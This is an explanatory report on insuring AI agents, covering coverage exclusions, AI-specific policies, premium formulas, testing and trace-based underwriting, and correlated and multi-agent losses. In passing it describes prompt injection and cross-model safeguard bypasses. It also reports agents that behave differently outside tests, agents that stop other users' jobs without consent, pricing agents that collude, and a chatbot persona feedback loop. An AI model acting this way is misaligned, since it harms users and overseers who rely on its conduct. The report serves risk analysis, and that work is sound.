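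The main argument against the exclusions is that they remove cover before customers can replace it. Rosanes points out that when ISO restricted cyber risks in general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. No state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offers an equivalent policy for generative AI. Businesses can legally buy policies from unlicensed insurers, but state guarantee funds generally do not pay claims if those insurers fail.

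Some companies may not know that they have lost AI cover, because a renewal document can run to hundreds of pages and a one-page endorsement that removes it is easy to miss. Erin Kenneally of DLTASKOP told Hinton that most companies have not bought AI policies, and she believes many have lost AI cover. She has no count of affected policies, and the filings do not provide one.

Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions may be necessary but consider them harmful on their own. They cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over worries about errors and malfunctions, and another in which over 90% wanted insurance tailored to AI. The second figure probably overstates the market, because some who want this insurance may not pay for it.

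AI exclusions are easiest to justify where an insurer never meant to cover AI and the customer can buy a suitable replacement. They are much harder to justify in technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which customers buy to cover mistakes in technology. A blanket exclusion removes much of the cover that a company using agents is paying for. Shumaker suggests narrower exclusions that policyholders can ask for, such as ones that require a closer causal link to AI, or that keep cover where AI was merely a tool or where something else also contributed to the harm.

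### Policies that cover AI by name

A small market for affirmative AI cover has developed alongside the exclusions. Leung and colleagues found that it consists largely of managing general agents, specialist firms that design and sell policies while established insurers supply the money to pay claims. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are examples. The table shows the cover available when the study recorded it in May 2026. Details of Testudo's triggers come from Big "I", and details of AXA XL's come from the insurer's launch announcement.

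| Product | What it pays for | Highest reported limit | Known restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | An AI model performs worse than the policyholder guaranteed to its customers | Set for each guarantee | Covers only the guarantee |
| Armilla AI Liability | Liability for model errors and agent failures | $25 million | Not published in detail |
| AIUC | Liability for an agent's false statements, infringement of intellectual property or leaks of data | $50 million | Linked to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
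| AXA XL generative AI endorsement | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of AI rules | None reported | Adds to a cyber policy; aimed at firms building their own models |
| Testudo | Others' financial loss, injury, property damage, defamation, infringement or data disclosure caused by AI outputs | None reported | Not open to firms that sell generative AI or customise models |

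Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018, far longer than the other policies have existed. Suppose a company promises customers that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. If it catches only 90%, Munich Re covers the compensation the company owes them. The policy suits tasks where performance can be measured. It would help the booking company only if that company had guaranteed something like a maximum rate of wrongful deletions.

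Armilla's cover for agent failures seems to fit the deletion best. AIUC's public description mentions data leaks, but the hotel's data was deleted, not leaked, so the company would need broader wording about agent failures. Under Testudo's policy, the dispute might be over whether a delete command is an AI "output". The model generated the command as text, which favours the company, although Testudo's description seems to be mainly about false or harmful content.

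Other products cover narrower losses. Coalition, a cyber insurer, offers an endorsement that pays the costs of responding to a deepfake (a convincing AI-made imitation of a person). It does not necessarily repay money that an employee sent to the impostor. Coverage for that loss may depend on the insured company's crime policy. HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary, launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026.

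Even AIUC's $50 million limit, the highest in the study, is modest for a large company. Trout and colleagues hope that combined layers of cover from several insurers can reach billions of dollars by 2030, but only with better standards, testing and shared data. The limits are also a poor guide to how readily these insurers pay claims. When Leung and colleagues wrote, Armilla and AIUC had each been selling AI liability cover for less than two years, and none of the products in their study had a published claims history.

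### Mapping threats to insurance

Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions to see which AI risks insurers say they cover. The threats included planted instructions, hijacked agents, false statements by a model and deepfake fraud, and most came from catalogues that security specialists maintain. The insurance items were 14 products that explicitly cover AI risks, six older types of insurance, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions.

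This produced 55 × 26, or 1,430, combinations. Three people independently assigned each combination one of four codes: affirmative, silent, excluded, or no public position. They used language models to find sources and check consistency but made the final decisions themselves. If a product page named a threat, they coded the combination as affirmative. If their only evidence was a single trade-press report, they coded it as silent. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious code when they could not agree.

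| Code | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | n/a |

The 52.7% comes from coding insurers' public statements, so it does not mean that insurance covers about half of AI risk. Leung and colleagues did not read the contracts that customers signed or check which claims insurers paid. A product page may advertise cover for "hallucination" while the policy limits it to a small sum or a few circumstances. They therefore call their affirmative count an upper bound and expect that a study of actual contracts would find substantially less.

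The percentage also depends on which products the researchers included. More than half of the 26 items were affirmative AI products. A specialist policy with few customers counted as much as standard cyber insurance, which every large insurer sells. Three products, from AIUC, Coalition and Armilla, accounted for 115 of the 243 affirmative codes. Some threats also overlap heavily, so one broad promise of coverage could receive several codes.

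The count of exclusions also depends on how the researchers read the policy wording. They coded Berkley's exclusion as removing 39 threats but the ISO endorsements as removing only three, because they counted only threats that the public wording directly captured. They acknowledge that, read literally, "arising out of" could exclude many more. If the ISO endorsements also removed 39 threats, and the 36 additional combinations are currently uncoded, the affirmative share would fall from 52.7% to about 49%.

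Several insurance products name false statements by a model, infringement of intellectual property and declining model performance. None affirmatively covers "shadow AI", which is employees' use of tools their company has not approved. An agent is easiest to exploit when it has access to private data, exposure to outsiders' content and a way to send information out. No product explicitly covers or excludes this combination. Leung and colleagues recommend that a company remove one of the three before looking for insurance.

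None of the 26 products covers the combined losses across many policyholders when a model that they share fails.

A companion study by the same group compared the 55 threats with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. What insurers offered to cover bore little relation to what had happened. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat but had only three affirmative codes, while gradual decline in a model's performance had seven and no recorded incidents. The second contrast is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because a model that slowly becomes less accurate seldom makes the news, and the companies that lose money from it may not have noticed.

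## How insurers can price agents without a claims history

None of the insurers selling AI cover has published a claims history, but each has to put a price on every policy. Trout and colleagues propose building the price from estimates about the agent itself:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − margin)

The first three terms are the usual expected-loss calculation. The next three adjust it for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the chance that one cause will produce claims from many customers. The margin has to cover the insurer's running costs as well as its profit, because the formula has no separate term for costs.

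### A worked premium

Suppose a financial firm's agent takes 500,000 actions a year, one action in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $40,000. The insurer expects five claims a year, costing $200,000 in total. It multiplies this by 0.8 because the agent has strong safeguards, by 1.5 because mistakes in finance tend to be expensive, and by 1.25 for accumulation risk. That gives $300,000. If the insurer's margin is 25% of the premium, the premium is $300,000 ÷ 0.75, or $400,000.

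All these figures are invented, and the premium is only as reliable as the least reliable of them. If the true rate is one claim in 20,000 actions, the insurer would face a claim every two weeks instead of every ten, and should have charged $2 million. It would collect $400,000 and expect to pay about $1.2 million in claims, before allowing for accumulation.

The adjustment factors can also count the same thing twice. If the insurer estimated the claim rate by testing this agent with its safeguards switched on, the rate already reflects them, and the 0.8 discount counts them again. If the $40,000 came from claims in finance, the 1.5 repeats information already in the severity figure. The factors are least likely to double count when the first three terms come from a broad average and the insurer uses the factors to adjust it for one customer.

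### What tests can measure

A performance test runs the agent on realistic tasks and counts how often it fails. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use the results in place of an actuarial table until claims data mature. Tests have the advantage over such a table of measuring the current version of the customer's own system, including its scaffolding and filters.

Rare failures are hard to measure this way. By the rule of three, an insurer needs 300,000 test actions without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. After 10,000 actions without a failure, the insurer can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, the premium in the example would be $12 million.

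An insurer can learn more by testing dangerous situations directly. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, and the agent obeys one planted instruction in 100. The agent would then obey a planted instruction in one of every 100,000 requests. Testing it on 10,000 planted instructions would produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate how often it obeys them to within roughly 20%. The insurer needs records of real use to estimate how often planted instructions appear, and attackers can change that rate at any time.

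Tests also count failures, many of which never become claims. For example, an agent may pay the wrong supplier and get the money back the same afternoon. To turn a failure rate into a claim rate, the insurer needs to know what share of failures people notice, fail to reverse and then claim for, which it can learn only from experience.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is a deliberate attempt to make the agent do harm. Trout and colleagues use it to estimate the upper end of severity, such as the most sensitive data that testers can extract or the largest payment they can trigger. A successful attack proves that a loss of that size is possible, but an attack may fail only because the testers were not clever enough. A payment limit that the bank enforces is therefore better evidence of the largest possible payment than any number of failed attacks.

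Chaos testing is recommended for systems with several agents. Testers corrupt one agent's output to see whether the other agents stop the error or spread it. General benchmarks are less useful for pricing because they compare models on standard tasks rather than in the customer's setting.

### What usage records and audits add

Insurers can measure exposure from usage records. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers and cloud companies could send these records to insurers automatically, much as devices in commercial vehicles report mileage. The records could include the number of tool calls, the model version, whether content filters are on, and how often the agent makes payments or modifies external systems.

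For a payment agent, the number and value of payments are a better measure of exposure than the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Some models use far more tokens than others to reason through a task. A firm that switches to such a model could double its token count while making the same number of payments.

Audits mainly supply the system factor. An auditor can check whether the agent's permissions match the customer's application form, whether the firm can reverse a bad change, and who has authority to stop the agent. An audit is more reliable than a questionnaire, which customers often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of audit with time in between to fix problems, then a full audit every year and tests every quarter.

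An audit can confirm that a safeguard exists without showing how much it reduces expected losses. Some defences against prompt injection keep an agent's instructions separate from the material it reads, which guarantees that certain attacks will fail. Others look for suspicious text and miss some of it. The first kind deserves a larger discount, but nobody has the claims data to say whether the premium should be multiplied by 0.8 or 0.4. Fire insurers use a version of this system that scores towns from 0 to 105.5 on their emergency communications, fire departments and water supply. It descends from a schedule published in 1915, so they have had a century of fires to check it against.

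### Standards as underwriting evidence

A certificate could save an underwriter much of this work if the standard behind it tested the right things. Trout and colleagues compare several standards, including ISO 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AIUC's AIUC-1. ISO 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization, which is unrelated to the Insurance Services Office that drafted the AI exclusions.

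| | ISO 42001 | NIST framework | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First released | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Revision | Every few years | Every few years | Every quarter |
| Scope | How a firm manages any machine-learning system | Risks of any machine-learning system, with a supplement on generative AI | Business use of systems built on language models, especially agents |
| Certificate | Yes | No | Yes |
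| Required test scores | None | None | Yes, with quarterly tests |
| Treatment of invented facts | Does not name them; asks the firm to define its own checks | Names them and recommends safeguards | Requires specific safeguards and outside testing |

An ISO 42001 certificate shows that a firm manages AI in an organised way. It gives no failure rate, so it may support a small discount but can't help estimate the probability term. The NIST framework offers no certificate. It may help more after a loss, because Trout and colleagues expect US courts to refer to it when judging whether a firm was careful. AIUC-1 is the only one of the three that produces test scores an insurer could put into the formula, although it has no controls for the model provider or the cloud company.

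This comparison involves a conflict of interest. AIUC sells insurance for agents, maintains AIUC-1 and employs three of the paper's authors. Trout's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes AIUC's business as developing the standards, auditing and risk models that insurers need. If insurers treat AIUC-1 as good evidence, more firms have a reason to get certified. The paper discloses the conflict, applies the same questions to every standard and lists drawbacks of AIUC-1, such as its rigidity and the burden on firms. But its questions about test scores and frequent revision favour a standard designed around both.

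The best evidence for any of these standards would be a comparison of claims from certified and uncertified agents doing similar work, but no one has published one. Even a lower claim rate among certified agents would not prove that certification caused it, because careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate. An insurer can still use the test results behind an AIUC-1 certificate, but it should ask for the individual scores and the number of tests as well as whether the agent passed.

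### Pricing from the trace

Trace-economic underwriting, a method proposed by Xu and colleagues, starts from the trace, or record, of what the agent did. The insured unit is an "episode", which consists of one customer, one task and the agent's trace for that task. The agent must also have a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions, so that the insurer can compare episodes. Traces of finished tasks help set the premium for later ones, and the trace of a task in progress can trigger a human review before the agent does something irreversible.

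The method gives every action five scores. In the paper's main example, a coding agent repairs the way a program reads dates and then runs a migration, a bulk change to the records in a live database. The migration scores as follows:

| Score | What it measures | Migration | Weight for coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | How hard the action is to undo | 0.90 | Multiplies the rest |
| Blast radius | How many files, records or people it affects | 0.70 | 0.35 |
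| Uncertainty | How unsure the agent's choice was | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Timing | When in the task it happened | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Attribution | How clearly the logs tie a loss to it | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The action's total is 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90), or 0.62. Of the agent's nine other actions, eight only read or checked something and score zero, and one, an edit to the program, scores 0.08. Xu and colleagues calculate a score of 0.29 for the whole task by adding 60% of the average action's score to 40% of the worst actions' score. A standard S-shaped formula then turns 0.29 into a 22% chance of a loss.

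The expected claim also depends on the contract:

expected claim = chance of loss × attribution × (1 − customer's share) × insured part of the loss

The insured part of a loss is the loss minus the deductible, up to the limit. Suppose a failed migration would cost $29,200, and the policy has a $2,000 deductible and a $25,000 limit. The loss above the deductible is $27,200, so the insured part is capped at $25,000. Suppose also that the estimated chance of a loss is 0.221, the customer bears 10% of each claim, and the attribution score, which stands for the chance that the evidence will support a claim, is 0.8. The expected claim is then 0.221 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $25,000, or about $3,980. The attribution score also raises the estimated chance of a loss, which is odd because clear logs don't make an accident more likely.

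The premium adds a charge for very bad outcomes:

premium = 1.05 × expected loss + 0.3 × average loss in the worst 5% of cases + $50

Xu and colleagues estimate the migration's expected loss at $6,453 and its average worst-case loss at about $18,327, assuming the policy has no deductible or limit and the customer bears no share of the loss. The premium is $12,324.

Two steps in this example do not follow the method's definitions. First, the "worst actions" should be the worst fifth, or two of the ten actions, but the example uses only the migration. Averaging the two lowers the chance of a loss from 22% to 13%. Second, the example puts the average of the worst 5% of cases below $29,200, which is impossible if a loss costs $29,200 on average and happens in more than 5% of cases. Correcting both errors gives a premium of about $12,800, close to the original because the errors nearly cancel.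 But the task would then fall below the 15% threshold for review, and the migration would go ahead without one.

Both premiums are more than 40% of the amount at risk, and each covers only a single task. Few customers would pay that much when the paper prices an engineer's review at $80. A review would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by just over 2%. For a task like this, the calculation is more useful for deciding when a person should review the agent's work than for setting a premium.

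Insurers still need to charge for bad outcomes. Xu and colleagues simulated an insurer with no outside capital or reinsurance. When the charge was 0.3 times the worst-case average, premiums covered claims and costs in only 23.8% of simulated periods. Raising the charge to 1.0 times that average increased the share to 79.8%, but then only about half of the simulated episodes were worth insuring without extra controls.

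### How well the method did

The largest reported improvement in pricing accuracy comes from a study of simulated customers. Xu and colleagues generated five sets of 5,000 episodes covering coding, finance, documents and customer support. A single price for every user of a product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode. Basing the price on the customer, task and trace together reduced the error to $569.

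Much of that gain was probably easy to get. The simulation assumes that an average claim costs $501,000 in finance and $4,100 for documents, so one flat price would be badly wrong. An insurer could remove much of the error by asking what the agent does, without reading any traces. The simulation also created each trace from the episode's hidden chance of failure plus a little random noise, and the method then estimated that chance from the trace. Real traces may contain much less information about the chance of failure.

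A test on 5,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' attempts at software tasks, suggests that the risk scores can predict which attempts fail better than chance. The scores had an AUC of 0.637, which means that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls reached 0.676, but its scores are harder to explain to a customer or a claims handler. The test also measured failed coding tasks, which are not the same as insured losses.

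Experts then reviewed 300 of the labels the method assigned to real traces and accepted 295 unchanged. Their review sheet already contained suggested answers, which tends to increase agreement. They gave the explanation of the loss a full "yes" in 53.7% of cases and a partial "yes" in the rest. The review supports the logic of the labels but can't confirm the dollar amounts, which came from public incidents and assumptions.

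The most practical result comes from a test on 1,000 real coding traces. Stopping the agent for review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. This required reviews in 18.8% of episodes. A simpler rule that stopped every deletion, database change or payment required reviews in 25.7% of episodes and left that average at about $5,000. Pricing alone did not reduce losses. The actions in these traces were real, but the losses were estimates, and Xu and colleagues assumed how much of each loss a review would prevent. The reduction would be smaller if tired reviewers approved everything.

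### Why the role has to be narrow

Xu and colleagues also offer a theorem about when an insurer can learn prices from traces. Traces are useful only if customers of the same product have different expected claims. If they do, the insurer still needs enough episodes to tell real differences from chance. Leaving out logarithmic terms, the number it needs grows in proportion to:

*B*⁴ × *R*⁴ × *d* ÷ *Δ*²

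*B* is the largest possible claim, *R* is the upper limit on the size of the measurements taken from a trace, *d* is the number of those measurements, and *Δ* is how much using the traces could improve on a single price per product. A defined role keeps *d* finite. If the insurer records five scores for each action and the role allows at most 50 actions, *d* is at most 250. Allowing 500 actions raises that limit to 2,500 and requires about ten times as many episodes.

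An unrestricted agent might book travel in the morning and rewrite a payroll system in the afternoon, so nobody can list in advance everything the insurer would need to measure. The paper concludes that insurers can't defensibly price such an agent from its traces. Its mathematics proves only that enough data is sufficient when an agent's role is bounded. It does not prove that learning is impossible without a bounded role, and the paper accepts that an insurer could compress a general agent's behavior into a finite set of measurements. Its objection is a sensible one about contracts, that neither the customer nor a claims handler could check the choice of measurements or tell which activities the premium covered.

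The theorem's assumptions are demanding even for a narrow role:

- Episodes must be independent and come from the same distribution. A model update changes the distribution, and a shared fault makes episodes fail together.
- Claims must have a maximum. A policy limit takes care of this.
- The expected claim must be a weighted sum of the measurements. The method's own action score multiplies irreversibility by the other scores, so the insurer would have to add those products as extra measurements.
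- The insurer must know what each past episode cost. For agents, this is the missing information that made the method necessary.

The formula also contains an unknown constant, so an insurer can't use it to calculate whether it needs 10,000 episodes or 10 million. In practice, the formula is useful as a warning that each new permission makes past traces a poorer guide. An insurer that prices a refund agent should therefore require the shop to give notice before letting the agent negotiate with suppliers.

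### Whether tests predict losses

The main objection to all these methods is that an agent may behave differently at work than in a test, as Summer Yue's agent did after behaving well on a small test inbox. Zhu accepts that developers' evaluations reveal how agents can fail, but says that they "do not constitute actuarial loss experience". Developers also have a reason to tune their agents to the test once a lower premium depends on the score. And a signal that indicates higher risk in one job can indicate lower risk in another. In coding, traces with many consequential actions tended to indicate trouble, but when Xu and colleagues tried a small set of customer-service tasks, some agents failed because the rules had stopped them from acting.

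How serious this is depends on how often claims occur. At 500,000 actions a year, the financial firm's insurer expects five claims if the tests were right and 25 if the true rate is 1 in 20,000, so it would probably notice the error within months. It could also plan how to adjust the premium by treating the tests as a small amount of claims experience, say two claims in 200,000 actions. If 25 claims occur in the first year's 500,000 actions, the combined rate is 27 in 700,000, or about 1 in 26,000, and the next premium rises from $400,000 to about $1.5 million. The insurer loses money in the first year, but a low policy limit can keep that loss manageable.

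Zhu points out that cyber insurance grew in a similar way, with insurers relying on scenarios, measures of exposure and reinsurance before they had long claims records. Their loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims, varied widely. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020, the gap between the quarter of large US cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios and the quarter with the highest widened from 53 to 74 percentage points, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers then raised their premiums.

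None of this helps with a loss that might happen once in 50 years. An insurer could undercharge for it by a factor of five and see nothing wrong for decades.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent for pricing rare disasters. Trout and colleagues describe nuclear insurers' pricing as "remarkably accurate" from at least the 1970s, even though the insurers had very little data. The claim probably rests on work by the economist William Wood, who compared insurers' prices with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

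Wood, in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, inferred accident rates from insurance premiums, using a method from Herbert Denenberg, a former state insurance commissioner. In 1973 insurers charged $1,000 a year for each million dollars of cover in the highest band, between $40 million and $95 million. About 58% of premiums, or $580 per million, was available to pay claims, so insurers would break even if an accident that large happened about once in 1,700 reactor-years. For an accident the size of Three Mile Island, which led to $25 million in damage claims, the premiums implied a rate of about once in 1,060 reactor-years. The industry had then recorded about 500 reactor-years. The government's safety study had implied a rate of once in 33,000 reactor-years.

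The insurers were therefore wrong by a factor of two, and the official study by a factor of 66. But this comparison depends on a single accident. One accident in 500 reactor-years is consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000, so it is good evidence against the official study but only weak evidence that the insurers had the right number. Wood explains that insurers set these rates by judgment, and that the head of the nuclear insurance pools said no company would commit its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. The price in the highest band may therefore have been the least that insurers would accept. They refused to sell cover above $95 million, so there is no price to check for a true catastrophe.

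Later evidence suggests that nuclear insurers charged too much. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, calculated that the average premium of $800,000 per reactor implied a 0.9% chance each year of an accident with serious damage outside the plant, at least 30 times the regulator's estimate. With 100 reactors, that would mean almost one such accident a year, far more than occurred. Dubin and Rothwell concluded that the insurers had very high costs, saw much more risk than the regulator did, or both. In 1983, the insurers' refund plan returned 37% of the premiums collected in 1973.

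The official study is the closest nuclear equivalent to pricing an agent from tests. Its engineers tried to list every event that could start an accident and traced each one to its possible results. As Wood notes, nobody can be sure such a list is complete, and anything left off makes the estimate too low. Tests of AI agents have the same bias, because they measure only failures that somebody thought to test for.

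Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, writes that nuclear insurers made up for missing data with models of how accidents happen and regular inspections by specialist engineers. Dubin and Rothwell report that after two years of operation, a reactor's safety record could lower its premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. Insurers could do the same for AI agents, though an agent's underlying model may change within a year, while a reactor's design stays much the same for decades.

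Insurers could also copy the refunds paid to nuclear plants. If the financial firm's insurer can't tell whether the right premium is $400,000 or $2 million, it could charge closer to $2 million and refund the excess if few claims arrive. The nuclear plants waited ten years for their refunds, but the insurer of an agent that takes 500,000 actions a year could learn much sooner which premium was closer to right, at least for the agent's ordinary mistakes.

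## Losses that hit many policyholders at once

Accumulation risk is the danger that one cause produces claims under many policies at once. An insurer exposed to it can have several profitable years and then receive hundreds of claims in a week. Trout and colleagues describe three kinds of cause: a supplier shared by many firms, a weakness or legal ruling that affects firms regardless of supplier, and interaction among different firms' agents.

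### Shared suppliers, weaknesses and rulings

Model providers are the best-known shared suppliers, but three cloud companies also supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. Application developers can spread faults too. Researchers found a flaw that could leak sensitive customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. A model provider can also cause trouble without making a mistake. If it retires a popular model, all the firms that relied on it have to move their agents to another one at about the same time.

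A firm can prepare for one supplier's failure by keeping a second supplier, but this doesn't help against a weakness that all suppliers share. Researchers have written prompts that defeat the safeguards of many different models, and have planted instructions that spread from one agent to the next. A flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a standard most agents use to connect to tools, could also reach agents built on any model. When Trout and colleagues wrote in mid-2026, such attacks existed only as demonstrations, and none had caused a major loss.

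A court ruling can raise insurers' costs even if AI agents behave no differently. Suppose an appeals court rules that a deployer must compensate customers for anything its agent does, however careful the deployer was. The ruling would make insurers liable, all at once, for claims they had expected to defeat. Under occurrence policies, it would also raise the cost of claims from past years, when insurers can no longer change the premiums for those years. According to Trout and colleagues, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

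### How concentrated the model market is

Trout and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the business market for models. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, put the figure at 88%. Their employer, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, published newer estimates in November 2026:

| Provider | Share of business spending, 2025 | Share of business spending, 2026 |
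|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All three | 88% | 95% |

These are shares of what businesses spend on connecting their software to models, not shares of firms or agents. For the 2025 figures, Menlo surveyed about 500 US decision-makers on how they divided their AI work among models, weighted the answers by company size and compared the results with published accounts. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for 4% of spending but 19% of usage. The three companies' closed models therefore accounted for at most 81% of usage.

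The order of providers changes when firms are asked which platform they mainly build agents on. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports that 33% of 162 firms named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. An insurer, however, needs to know how many of its own policyholders depend on each model and how much their policies could pay. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks such figures.

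Backup providers reduce the risk of simultaneous losses. Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a second provider's model ready to take over, and that each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. In a panel of about 1,000 companies cited in a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, around 85% use OpenAI's models or applications and around 55% use Anthropic's, so at least about 40% must use both. But a company that writes code with one provider's model and answers customers with the other's may be unable to swap them.

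Backups also work much better against outages than against bad decisions. The shop's software detects an outage at once and can switch to the backup. But if a faulty update makes the refund agent too generous, the model keeps responding normally, so the backup stays idle until somebody notices the refunds. The shop then has to run its agent on a model it may have tested far less.

### Why selling more policies does not help

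Xu and colleagues show with a short calculation why pooling can't remove this risk. In most years, policyholders' losses are independent. With probability *q*, however, a common failure raises everyone's expected loss in the same year. As the insurer sells more policies, the variance of its average loss per policy approaches:

*q* × (1 − *q*) × (average loss in a failure year − average loss in an ordinary year)²

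Suppose the chance of a common failure is 1% a year, and the average loss per policy is $50,000 in a failure year and $500 in an ordinary one. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50,000 + 0.99 × $500, or $995 per policy. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches 0.01 × 0.99 × $49,500², which does not depend on the number of policies. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about $4,925.

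The table compares this insurer with one whose policies have the same expected loss but produce claims independently of one another. It assumes that every claim costs $50,000, that 1% of policyholders have a claim in an ordinary year, and that every policyholder has one in a failure year.

| Policies sold | Standard deviation per policy, independent claims | Standard deviation per policy, 1% chance of common failure | Claims in a failure year |
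|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,983 | $6,983 | $50,000 |
| 100 | $698 | $4,950 | $5 million |
| 1,000 | $221 | $4,928 | $50 million |
| 10,000 | $70 | $4,925 | $500 million |

If the premium is the expected loss divided by 0.75, an insurer with 1,000 policies collects about $1.3 million a year. To survive a failure year, it needs nearly $49 million more, or about $49,000 per policy. If its investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, each policy costs another $3,900 a year, about four times its expected loss. Leung and colleagues conclude that customers could not plausibly pay a premium high enough to cover the largest correlated loss.

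Reinsurers can cover moderate AI failures even when they hit many policyholders at once. A reinsurer that also covers hurricanes and earthquakes can hold one fund against all three risks, since they will seldom strike in the same year, and each customer then pays for only part of the fund.

An insurer can also spread its customers across model providers. Suppose each provider has an independent 1% chance of failure, and each customer depends on one provider. With customers divided equally among three providers, the standard deviation falls from $4,925 to about $2,840. Failures become about three times as frequent, but each one hits only a third of the customers. If customers are divided in proportion to Menlo's spending figures, the standard deviation is about $2,600 with the 2025 shares and $3,100 with the 2026 shares. Anthropic's growth has made this diversification less effective, and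 an insurer could restore the lost benefit only by turning away customers who use the most popular models.

### When agents of different firms interact

Agents can also cause widespread losses when no model is faulty and nobody attacks them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, identify three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- In miscoordination, agents fail to fit their actions together. Two firms' delivery agents might each assume that the other will give way at a shared loading dock.
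- In conflict, agents pursue incompatible goals, as when two purchasing agents cancel each other's reservations to get the last of a scarce part.
- In collusion, agents cooperate against the interests of users or society. Rival shops' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high.

Insurers should worry most about what Hammond and colleagues call destabilising dynamics, in which agents change each other's behavior in a feedback loop. Trout and colleagues compare this to bank runs and to "flash crashes", in which automated traders respond to each other's sales and prices collapse within minutes. A fault in one firm's agent could then cause losses at firms that did not know the agent existed.

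*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied the milder problem of agents that share a scarce resource. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and tested up to five recent models in each. In some runs a single agent served every user, while in others each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The table shows average results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

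| Setting | What users share | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software project | Time before a release deadline | Value of completed changes, relative to the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with patients' information spread over several calls | Fully booked calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

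In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

The causes differed between settings. In the research group, many agents never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than runs without it, so the group's results alone would not have shown the harm to individual users.

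In the personal-assistant setting, the agent that placed the order had nearly always received the user's request, but it had read the message before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. When the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran those runs unchanged. In the clinic, however, teams whose agents couldn't message each other did as well as or better than teams whose agents could on four of the five models, probably because the agents could still read shared notes about patients.

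The clinic result is the most worrying for a liability insurer because a patient who misses an urgent appointment may be injured. But better instructions raised the score of Opus 5's team from 71% to 95% across all the clinic scenarios, above the single agent's 84%. A clinic can write such instructions for the agents on its own system, but nobody has that authority over agents from unrelated firms that meet on the open internet. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that these agents may have no team leader or shared rules.

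The experiments are good evidence that miscoordination and conflict happen between agents with different users, but they provide little evidence about how far losses could spread and do not test whether a failure can pass from one firm to another. The largest team had 52 agents, the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the harm stayed within one calendar or budget.

Outside simulations, there are only partial examples of a chain of losses among different firms' agents. In 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. Bing then found the posts and used them in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. Trout and colleagues call this a feedback loop that nobody designed, but it caused no known financial loss. Paliskara and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which OpenAI's agents took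 over a German wiki. In each case, the agents belonged to a single developer and shared a goal. A full chain has so far appeared only in thought experiments and in comparisons with older trading software.

### Limits and exclusions

Insurers currently control the total they could owe from one event mainly with low policy limits and exclusions. Limits alone may not be enough, since an insurer with 1,000 policies and a $1 million limit on each would owe $1 billion if every policy paid out in full.

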